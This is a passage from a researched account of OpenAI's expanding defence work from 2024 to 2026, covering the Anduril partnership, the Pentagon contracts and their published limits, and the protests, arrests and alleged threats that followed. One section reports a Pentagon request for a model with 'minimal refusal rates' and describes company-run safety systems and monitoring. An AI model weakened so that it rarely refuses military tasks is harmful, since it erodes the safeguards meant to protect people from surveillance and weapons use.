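That autumn OpenAI published its case for national security work. Its first example of a use that fitted its mission was the DARPA project the protesters had objected to ("we already collaborate with DARPA"). It then mentioned administrative help for the US Agency for International Development and research with Los Alamos National Laboratory. This is some of the best evidence for Elmore's "foot in the door" claim, because OpenAI was citing a harmless project while arguing for more work of the same general kind.

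On 4 December 2024 OpenAI announced a partnership with the weapons maker Anduril. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Partners With Anduril to Build AI for Anti-Drone Systems* (2024) called it OpenAI's "most significant push yet into the defense sector". Axios' *OpenAI, Anduril partner on AI drone-defense plan* (2024) reported that the companies planned to train OpenAI's models on Anduril's data about drones, so that Anduril's systems could "detect, assess and respond to potentially lethal aerial threats in real time".

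Less than ten months after the protest, OpenAI was working in the area where its new usage policy was least clear. The policy still prohibited developing or using weapons, but OpenAI and Anduril could argue that they were protecting soldiers and that the targets were machines. The press release, printed in ASDNews' *Anduril Partners with OpenAI to Advance US AI Leadership* (2024), also mentioned threats from "legacy manned platforms", meaning aircraft with people in them, but said the partnership would focus on unmanned ones. If a weapon includes the system that directs it, as Suchman holds, OpenAI was now helping to build part of a weapon, though on a narrower definition it was helping to build a defence against one.

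### The Pentagon contracts of 2025

The Pentagon announced its award to OpenAI on 16 June 2025. Reuters' *OpenAI wins $200 million US defense contract* (2025) quotes the department as saying that OpenAI would develop prototypes for "both warfighting and enterprise domains". OpenAI's own announcement gave milder examples: health care for service members and their families, purchasing data, and "proactive cyber defense". The company added that all uses had to be consistent with its usage policies.

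OpenAI's Pentagon contract was worth up to $200 million. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI bags $200M Pentagon contract to explore defense industry AI applications* (2025) reported that the Pentagon was paying $2 million up front. OpenAI also had a $3.5 million contract with US Cyber Command, the military's cyberwarfare branch. Poulson's *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* described it as the company's largest public payout from the federal government. Paul Nakasone, who used to lead Cyber Command, sits on OpenAI's board.

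Albon (2025), in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*, reported that by mid-July the Pentagon had engaged Google, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI as well as OpenAI. The Intercept later obtained more than 400 pages of the four companies' contract documents, many of them heavily redacted, through a lawsuit under the Freedom of Information Act, and reported on them in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). Each contract was worth up to $200 million, for prototypes meant to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making".

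The companies were selling the Pentagon advice as well as software. They would comment on its AI strategy and could receive briefings on its missions. They also agreed to forecast the risks of their own future models. Khlaaf, the engineer who had criticised the 2024 policy change, called this a conflict of interest.

### The agreement of 27 February 2026

By early 2026 OpenAI was preparing to offer ChatGPT through GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform for AI tools. Semafor's *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* reported that the Pentagon wanted permission for "all lawful uses", which would prevent a supplier from adding its own restrictions. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reported that the Pentagon approved an OpenAI product for unclassified work on 31 August, after months of security testing.

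The same phrase caused a public fight over classified work. Anthropic's model Claude was the first the military integrated into its most sensitive work, and Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. On Thursday 26 February, Altman told OpenAI's staff in a memo that these limits were also among his "main red lines", along with keeping humans involved in high-stakes automated decisions, but he also wanted a deal with the Pentagon. According to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight*, employees of OpenAI and Google signed a letter that day supporting Anthropic and urging their executives to resist pressure from the Pentagon.

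On Friday President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the administration labelled the company a "supply chain risk". *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon* (Goldman, 2026) reported that Altman told a staff meeting that afternoon that an agreement was emerging, and that he announced it a few hours later. A federal judge overturned Anthropic's "supply chain risk" designation in August.

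OpenAI published some of the contract's wording on Saturday. The main clause lets the Pentagon use the models "for all lawful purposes". OpenAI also announced three limits, but the clauses meant to secure them were narrower than the limits it announced.

| Limit OpenAI announced | Published wording | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No directing autonomous weapons | Not "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control" | Weapons for which no rule requires human control |
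| No mass domestic surveillance | No "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information" | Monitoring that is subject to some constraint |
| No high-stakes automated decisions | None that "require approval by a human decisionmaker" under the same rules | Decisions for which no rule requires human approval |

The clause on weapons also cites a Pentagon directive from January 2023. As OpenAI summarised it, the directive requires rigorous testing of autonomous systems before the military deploys them, which assumes that the military may have such systems. Built In's *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* explained that Anthropic wanted to ban certain uses whether or not they were legal, whereas OpenAI's contract would permit them if existing law or Pentagon policy did.

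Besides relying on the contract, OpenAI would run the models itself in the cloud, with its own safety systems, and employees with security clearances would monitor their use. Altman told staff that if a model refused a task, the government would not force OpenAI to make it comply. These controls could be quite strong, since a company that runs a model can block a request without going to court. OpenAI also argued that fully autonomous weapons need a model on the device, which the agreement did not allow. That would exclude a drone that carries its own copy of the model, but it might not exclude one that receives its targets from a server.

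### The revision and the doubts about enforcement

Altman soon admitted that the company "shouldn't have rushed" the announcement and that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy" (Nolan, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*). On 2 March OpenAI published additional terms. They bar the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including tracking them with personal data bought from companies, such as phone locations. Defence intelligence agencies would need a separate agreement.

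Critics had worried about intelligence work under Title 50, the part of US law that generally governs covert intelligence gathering and covert action. Fortune (2026) reported that Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, had told a colleague that the contract did not cover such work. She later named the excluded agencies, including the National Security Agency and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. The latter is Phillip Chudoba's agency, whose interest in tools like ChatGPT had seemed to conflict with OpenAI's old ban. The agency still could not use OpenAI's services under the main military agreement two years after the company deleted the ban.

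Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, called the new surveillance terms "a significant improvement" but pointed out that they did nothing about autonomous weapons. Other legal experts questioned whether anyone could enforce the restrictions. The published text gives several reasons for doubt:

- The word "intentionally" makes a violation harder to prove, because someone would have to establish what the Pentagon meant to do.
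- OpenAI said that the contract held the government to surveillance and weapons rules as they stood at the time, even if those rules later changed. The published clauses cite only the weapons directive by the date of a particular version, and no published sentence fixes the surveillance laws in the form they had in February 2026.
- If the government broke the terms, OpenAI said, the company could end the contract. It would first have to find out what had happened on a classified network, and then be willing to give up the customer.

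Anthropic's experience made that last step look risky. A Pentagon official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the added language showed the dispute had never been about mass surveillance, which suggests the department did not think it had conceded much.

Outsiders could not resolve these questions because they had only excerpts of the contract. Some OpenAI employees and independent analysts asked for independent lawyers to read all of it and explain it to concerned staff. The version that The Intercept obtained in September contained a section on "System Oversight", but the government had redacted the entire section. Another passage allows the company's engineers to work in "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands. OpenAI had presented its engineers as a safeguard, and they may well be one, but the contract also assigns them to help the military use the system.

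Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, found a more troubling clause in the released files, a request for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI said the document was an earlier draft and that it had rejected the language. The reporters had asked only for final contracts, and none of the files was marked as a draft. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then retracted this hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. The Pentagon evidently wanted the clause, but it is unclear whether OpenAI ever accepted it.

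Opposition inside OpenAI continued after the letter. Aidan McLaughlin, a research scientist, wrote publicly that he did not think "this deal was worth it". Caitlin Kalinowski, who led the company's robotics work, resigned over the agreement in March, saying that surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomy had deserved more deliberation. Elmore had hoped in 2024 that employees would leave or "agitate from within", and some now did. Nothing connects their decisions to her protest, and the dispute with Anthropic is enough to explain them.

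### The rules at the end of 2026

On 8 July 2026 OpenAI published a general framework for its national security work. OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) applied the framework's principles to the company's existing Pentagon work and listed recent cybersecurity partnerships with governments including Australia, Japan and Germany. Makanju had said in Davos that the company was concentrating on American agencies for now. Tucker's *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI* (2026) reported that NATO was a customer by November and that its operators had built and deployed AI agents in an exercise with OpenAI's help.

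The principles were more explicit about military uses than Felix had been in January 2024. OpenAI wrote that uses related to targeting were "not categorically disallowed" but would get heightened scrutiny. It also did not exclude offensive operations, because it thought the line between offence and defence depended too much on context.

OpenAI still required "appropriate human judgment" over the use of force, but a person did not have to approve every action. People could decide in advance what kind of target a system may attack, where, and for how long. On its own, this requirement would allow some weapons that pick their own targets within those limits. The Pentagon agreement's separate limit on directing autonomous weapons still applied, and OpenAI considered it consistent with the requirement.

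OpenAI also changed its usage policy. The version in force since 20 November prohibits "weapons development, procurement, or use, including conventional weapons", wording OpenAI had adopted by October 2025. It also requires OpenAI's approval for national security uses, and this time OpenAI mentioned the subject in the changelog.

Rolling back the 2024 change was the smaller demand made by Elmore and her co-organisers. OpenAI's written policy now partly does this, since following the general rules is again not enough for military customers to get access. But OpenAI can approve them, and it may exempt particular partners from "certain restrictions" in the policy. It has not said whether these include the ban on weapons. OpenAI does far more military work than it did at the time of the protest, even though its written rule for customers is now stricter.

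### How the prediction held up

The demand that OpenAI take no military clients failed completely. The prediction that its military work would grow was correct, and it grew quickly. The prediction about weapons is harder to judge. OpenAI worked with a weapons maker on stopping drones, including by shooting them down, and then declined to rule out targeting. The released contracts do not show that the military has used OpenAI's models to choose targets. Elmore had also asked how anyone could know that OpenAI would not delete the weapons ban next. OpenAI kept the ban and lengthened it, but may have made it easier to waive.

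None of this shows that the DARPA project or the deleted phrase caused what followed. Other companies evidently ended up in much the same position without starting exactly as OpenAI did. Anthropic's rules in early 2024 had no general ban on military work to delete, yet its model reached classified networks before OpenAI signed its own agreement. According to The Intercept, the Wall Street Journal reported that US Central Command used Anthropic's technology for "target identification" in Iran. xAI was not among the companies helping with DARPA's competition in January 2024, but it got the same kind of contract in 2025 and accepted the Pentagon's terms for classified work.

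Government demand explains more of this pattern. The Pentagon approached four leading AI developers within about a month and later pressed them to accept the same standard of lawful use. Competition between the companies probably helped the Pentagon. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton School's Accountable AI Lab, told Nolan that the companies had let the administration "play them off against one another". In February 2026, Altman was negotiating for OpenAI to take a rival's place while saying that he shared the rival's limits.

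Elmore's idea fits the later steps better. The February 2026 agreement amended the 2025 prototype contract, so one piece of military work led directly to a more sensitive one. By then OpenAI also had security-cleared staff and a relationship with the department. The DARPA competition has no similar link to the 2025 contract, which came from a different Pentagon office. At most, OpenAI used the competition as a respectable example when it wanted to do more.

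Max had been concerned with what OpenAI would learn if nobody objected. In 2026 many people did object, and OpenAI changed the surveillance terms within days but kept the deal. Public pressure seems to have affected the conditions of the work more than the decision to do it.

Even if the deletion didn't cause the expansion, it could still have been a good warning sign. OpenAI said in January 2024 that it wanted to be able to discuss national security uses, and a company that removes an obstacle to such discussions is fairly likely to have them. This supports the organisers' prediction, but if demand and competition drove the expansion, persuading OpenAI to leave DARPA's contest, as they wanted, would probably have delayed it very little.

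The record is also mixed for Samin. His complaint was about what readers would believe in February 2024, and a contract signed in 2025 does not make the announcement accurate about the work OpenAI was doing then. He also argued that OpenAI could serve the Pentagon under separate agreements whatever its public policy said. The 2026 agreement, which has its own negotiated limits, is a clear example. So is the military's early access through Microsoft. Gizmodo reported a Microsoft spokesperson's confirmation that Microsoft's terms governed that service.

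But the public policy mattered more than Samin's argument suggested. In 2025, OpenAI promised that the Pentagon's uses would comply with its usage policies. If those policies had still included the ban on "military and warfare," the company would have had to delete it, write an exception or explain why a contract for "warfighting" did not violate it. Samin had also said that the benign projects OpenAI described were no reason for alarm. He was right about those projects, but they were a poor guide to the work OpenAI would accept two years later.

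## Later protests at OpenAI and the break between the organisers

The alliance between PauseAI US and No AGI ended within months of the February 2024 protest. Later in 2024 Kirchner founded Stop AI with Guido Reichstadter, and by October its members were blocking OpenAI's doors.

### The split over breaking the law

Goldman reported that Kirchner and Reichstadter had both been involved in PauseAI and wanted it to take up civil disobedience. "I kicked them out," Elmore told her. PauseAI US similarly said in its November 2025 statement that its leaders had not allowed the two men to chain themselves to OpenAI's doors or obstruct people leaving, and that this was why they founded Stop AI. Both accounts come from Elmore's side, and Kirchner might have described the parting differently. But they fit what Stop AI did next and what Reichstadter had done before. In 2022 he had chained himself to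 a security fence and climbed a bridge in Washington to protest against the Supreme Court's abortion ruling.

Elmore and Kirchner worked together in February 2024 despite their different views on AGI, but could no longer do so once they disagreed about whether to obey the law.

Reichstadter told KQED that the group had been "nonviolently blocking the doors of OpenAI" from October 2024 to February 2025. In the best documented of these actions, on 22 February 2025, he locked a steel chain through the handles of the front door, and several protesters sat down in front of it. They wanted the company shut down and AGI permanently banned by the government, according to Fox LA's *'Stop AI' organization protest outside OpenAI headquarters*. The group had said that at least six people would risk arrest, and police arrested three.

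It was a Saturday and the offices were closed, so the chain probably kept few people from working. Elmore had timed her protest to reach employees, but Stop AI was increasingly trying to make its case to a jury. Its defendants admitted to KQED that they had obstructed OpenAI's business, and said they were going to trial to publicise their cause. A member of their defence team served Altman with a subpoena while he was on stage at a San Francisco theatre.

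The case that reached a jury was against Wynd Kaufmyn, who had taught computer science at City College of San Francisco for more than 40 years. She planned to use the necessity defence, which excuses a crime committed to prevent a greater harm. About 20 Stop AI members held a press conference before her court appearance, but Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026) reported that no other news outlet came.

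According to the prosecution's account in the San Francisco District Attorney's *JURY CONVICTS WOMAN OF TRESPASSING AND INTERFERING WITH BUSINESS AFTER CHAINING DOORS* (2026), police told the protesters that they could continue if they moved a few feet to the public pavement, and they refused. PauseAI US says it holds its protests on the pavement, and whether to stay there was more or less what the two groups had split over. The District Attorney announced Kaufmyn's conviction on 9 June 2026.

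KALW (2025) connected the trial to a different incident in 2024, when three members chained themselves to the doors to keep employees out. The group also faced charges from 2024, and KALW may have combined two events.

Other activists have since used similar methods. *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (Wilkins, 2026) reported that 13 students occupied OpenAI's Washington office for two hours in August 2026 before being removed.

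### The alleged threat of November 2025

On Friday 21 November 2025, OpenAI told employees in San Francisco to stay inside their offices. WIRED, which broke the story, quoted an internal message saying that a man from Stop AI had "expressed interest in causing physical harm to OpenAI employees". According to Goldman, people who called the police that day said Kirchner had threatened to go to several OpenAI offices and "murder people". KQED more cautiously reported threats that authorities believed he had made.

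These reports describe what callers, police and the company alleged. None quotes a threat in Kirchner's own words or describes an attack on OpenAI's staff. WIRED also reported that a senior member of OpenAI's security team told employees there was no indication of "active threat activity" at that time.

Stop AI said in its statement that, in the preceding days, Kirchner had assaulted a member who refused to give him access to the group's money, and had made statements renouncing nonviolence. According to the group, this made the member afraid that Kirchner might get a weapon and use it against employees of AI companies. Stop AI said it had expelled him and warned the police, and that it did not know of any specific threat. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* summarised the statement as saying that the member had stopped Kirchner from trying to buy weapons. That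 is a stronger claim than Stop AI made, since the group described a fear about what he might do with the money.

Kirchner wrote on social media that he was no longer part of Stop AI. He missed a court hearing on the day of the lockdown, and a judge issued a warrant for his arrest. When Gazetteer SF asked about him in 2026, nobody in Stop AI had seen him since. Kaufmyn turned to the livestream camera and asked him to get in touch.

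PauseAI US responded to the lockdown by condemning violence and calling Stop AI "a completely separate organization" with which it had never worked. In the same statement, it acknowledged the 2024 protest with Kirchner but said it had done most of the organising. That claim is hard to check because PauseAI US did not say what Kirchner had contributed, and it had an obvious reason to play down his role.

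The distinction between the groups mattered again in April 2026, after a 20-year-old man allegedly tried to firebomb Altman's home. Both groups said he had never been a member. He had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server, but PauseAI said none explicitly called for violence. Elmore told Goldman that she felt "really smeared" by the association. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has long criticised both groups, argued that talk of imminent extinction can radicalise anxious young people even when nobody advocates violence. On that view, Elmore's strictness about the law would not be enough, because the risk comes from the message both groups share. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, thought such groups were too easily conflated and warned that ignoring their concerns could feed resentment.

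### The demonstration of 3 March 2026

Neither group organised the later protest that most resembled the one in February 2024. On Tuesday 3 March 2026, four days after OpenAI announced its agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks, people gathered outside OpenAI's headquarters under the name QuitGPT. *'Cancel ChatGPT'* (Farrant, 2026) described QuitGPT as an online campaign to get people to stop using ChatGPT.

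QuitGPT's organisers told the interviewer in *Raving Against the Machine* that they started it over a donation by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife to a political fund supporting Trump. Farrell (2026), in *Pentagon deal sparks protest outside of OpenAI HQ in San Francisco*, gave the amount as $25 million. Like PauseAI US two years earlier, QuitGPT already had a complaint about OpenAI when the company's dealings with the Pentagon made the news. But QuitGPT held its protest because of the Pentagon agreement, whereas Elmore had added the Pentagon to a protest she was already planning.

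The slogans reflect this. Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* reports that the crowd chanted "we don't want a robot war" and "no AI surveillance state". Local News Matters (2026) recorded signs reading "Sam Altman is watching you" and "No killer robots" chalked on the pavement. The 2024 organisers also had a slogan about the Pentagon, but their announcement put it after the danger of extinction.

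Protesters made nearly the same appeal to OpenAI's staff as in 2024, chanting "Quit your job!" and chalking it on the street. This time there is some evidence of how employees reacted. Platformer's reporter saw a handful of people, whom he took to be employees, walk in and out while carefully avoiding eye contact. Snappr's *Tech backlash grows as OpenAI faces protest over military AI ties* described others watching from a second-floor gym.

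QuitGPT wanted OpenAI to bar the use of its AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons, and to stop its executives from donating to Trump and to the technology industry's political funds. The military limits were close to those Anthropic had fought the Pentagon over, and a company could meet them and still sell to the Pentagon, as Anthropic had been doing. The 2024 organisers, by contrast, had asked OpenAI to refuse all military clients, although it was doing far less for the military then.

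Most of the protesters Platformer interviewed used AI regularly, some of them daily. Many had recently given up ChatGPT, and several said they had no need to because they were already loyal to Anthropic's Claude. The US military was also using Claude, so by the standard of the 2024 announcement they should have been protesting against Anthropic too. QuitGPT's organisers said they were "not an anti-AI movement", and switching chatbots did nothing to bring about a pause in AI development.

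The crowd's other concerns were very mixed. Perrin Milliken, who works at a climate nonprofit, appears in three reports with a different emphasis in each:

- Before the protest, she told Farrell that she was worried about privacy and the government's access to people's data.
- She talked to Platformer about data centres' use of water and electricity, and about how quickly OpenAI had accepted the government's wishes. She had not been following the Pentagon issue closely.
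- In a quotation that Landymore took from Business Insider, she blamed AI for pollution and higher electricity bills.

She could easily hold all these views at once, but one report alone would have made her seem like a privacy campaigner, and another like an environmentalist. A few quotations therefore don't reliably show why a crowd came. A software engineer at the same protest objected mainly to the government's retaliation against Anthropic, and a retired teacher disliked the power of billionaires.

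David Krueger, a computer science professor, told the other protesters that AI "will kill everybody" and said he hoped to form a "broad anti-AI coalition". He was talking about extinction at a protest prompted by the Pentagon agreement, so his situation was roughly the reverse of the pro-Palestinian activists' in 2024. Platformer's reporter doubted that the crowd was a coalition at all.

Some protesters could quote details of OpenAI's contract, and others had seen only a headline or two. Samin had found similar gaps in protesters' knowledge in 2024, but in 2026 some of the contract's wording was public. OpenAI had revised the contract the night before the rally, so the rally cannot have caused the revision, although the online backlash may have contributed.

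### The marches for a pause

On Saturday 21 March 2026, less than three weeks later, a group called Stop the AI Race led a march from Anthropic's headquarters to the offices of OpenAI and xAI. Dada (2026) reported in *AI safety groups protest in San Francisco, demand development pause* that PauseAI and QuitGPT members took part. A Stop AI leader told Goldman that her group had also joined. PauseAI and Stop AI were therefore on the same march two years after the February 2024 protest, but this does not mean that they had resumed organising together.

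The marchers asked the companies' chief executives to agree publicly to a conditional pause, in which the leading laboratories would all stop at the same time. Elmore had looked to governments to impose a pause, whereas this one would depend on the companies' promises. The condition answers a standard objection to voluntary restraint, that a company that stops alone loses the race. A chief executive who made the promise would give up nothing until the rivals agreed, so the promise might never have any effect.

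According to Hunter's *Photos* (2026), hundreds of people joined another march on 11 July, from OpenAI to Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They carried banners reading "STOP THE AI RACE" and "PAUSE AI". On 20 October, a new nonprofit called Irreplaceable organised walkouts across 50 American cities and college campuses to demand regulation by Congress and a freeze on AI development. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) reported that about two dozen people came to the walkout at OpenAI.

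### Turnout and the choice of demand

Crowd counts for 3 March 2026 differ by a factor of almost three. Platformer reported about three dozen people, and Business Insider's *I was at a QuitGPT protest* gave 40 to 50. Landymore wrote of "some fifty", but he quoted Business Insider and may have relied on its count. Snappr gave 50 to 75. A photographer's caption in thomashunter.name's *SF OpenAI Pentagon Protest 01* (2026) gave the highest figure, around one hundred. QuitGPT had planned a two-hour rally, so some observers may have counted at different times.

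| Date | Main demand | Turnout |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 12 February 2024 | Stop developing AGI; end Pentagon work | "Dozens" (VentureBeat) |
| Saturday 22 February 2025 | Close OpenAI; ban AGI | No total; three arrests (Fox LA) |
| Tuesday 3 March 2026 | Limits on military and surveillance uses | About 36 to 100 |
| Saturday 21 March 2026 | Conditional pause | Nearly 200 (Dada) |
| Saturday 11 July 2026 | End the AI race | "Hundreds" (Hunter) |
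| Tuesday 20 October 2026 | Freeze and regulation | About two dozen (KQED) |

The two largest crowds came to marches that demanded a pause or an end to the race, but that demand may not explain their size. Both marches were on Saturdays and visited several companies. Open Magazine's *‘QuitGPT’* gave the date and route of the March one beforehand, whereas Platformer called the protest of 3 March "spur-of-the-moment". The October walkout also demanded a halt to development, but its turnout was about the same as the lowest count for any of these events. It was on a Tuesday, and its organisers were spreading their supporters over many cities.

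All three weekday protests with a reported turnout drew between two dozen and a hundred people, whatever they demanded, so the day of the week could explain as much of the difference in turnout as the demand does. QuitGPT members also joined the march in March, so some of the people counted at a protest for a pause may have become involved because of the Pentagon.

The comparison between 2024 and 2026 is a little more informative. Elmore had more than a month to prepare, while QuitGPT assembled a similar or perhaps larger crowd within days of the news. This suggests that it had become easier to mobilise people over military AI. But the public knew much more about AI by 2026, and OpenAI's agreement was much bigger news than a change to its usage policy. Hundreds of people had also marched in London on 28 February, the day after OpenAI announced the agreement. The organisers had presumably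 planned that march earlier, so the agreement is unlikely to explain most of its turnout.

The military issue seems to have drawn far more support online, though the numbers are QuitGPT's own. Farrant reported its claim that more than 1.5 million people had taken action, which could mean cancelling a subscription or only sharing a message. Its organisers later claimed about four and a half million supporters and estimated that they had directly caused some 200,000 cancellations. Even if both figures are right, fewer than one supporter in twenty cancelled because of the campaign. Leaving ChatGPT for a competitor is also much easier than standing outside an office, so these totals are weak evidence of how many people the issue could bring to a protest.

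### Whether the 2026 organisers drew on the 2024 protest

There is no evidence that QuitGPT's organisers knew of the February 2024 protest. In *Raving Against the Machine* they traced their campaign to the Brockman donation and did not mention PauseAI, No AGI or the deleted ban on military uses. Landymore recalled the earlier protest but did not attribute the comparison to anyone in the crowd. The similarities are easy to explain without borrowing, since people angry about OpenAI's military work would naturally go to its headquarters and appeal to its staff.

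The march of 21 March has a closer connection to the 2024 protest. aitoolsjp's *Nearly 200 Protesters Demand AI Development Pause in San Francisco* (2026) named Michaël Trazzi as a representative of Stop the AI Race. Trazzi hosts The Inside View, the programme on which Elmore had discussed her plans for the 2024 protest, so he almost certainly knew about that protest. Platformer also credited him with photographs of the QuitGPT demonstration. None of this shows that he helped organise that demonstration or modelled the march on Elmore's protest.
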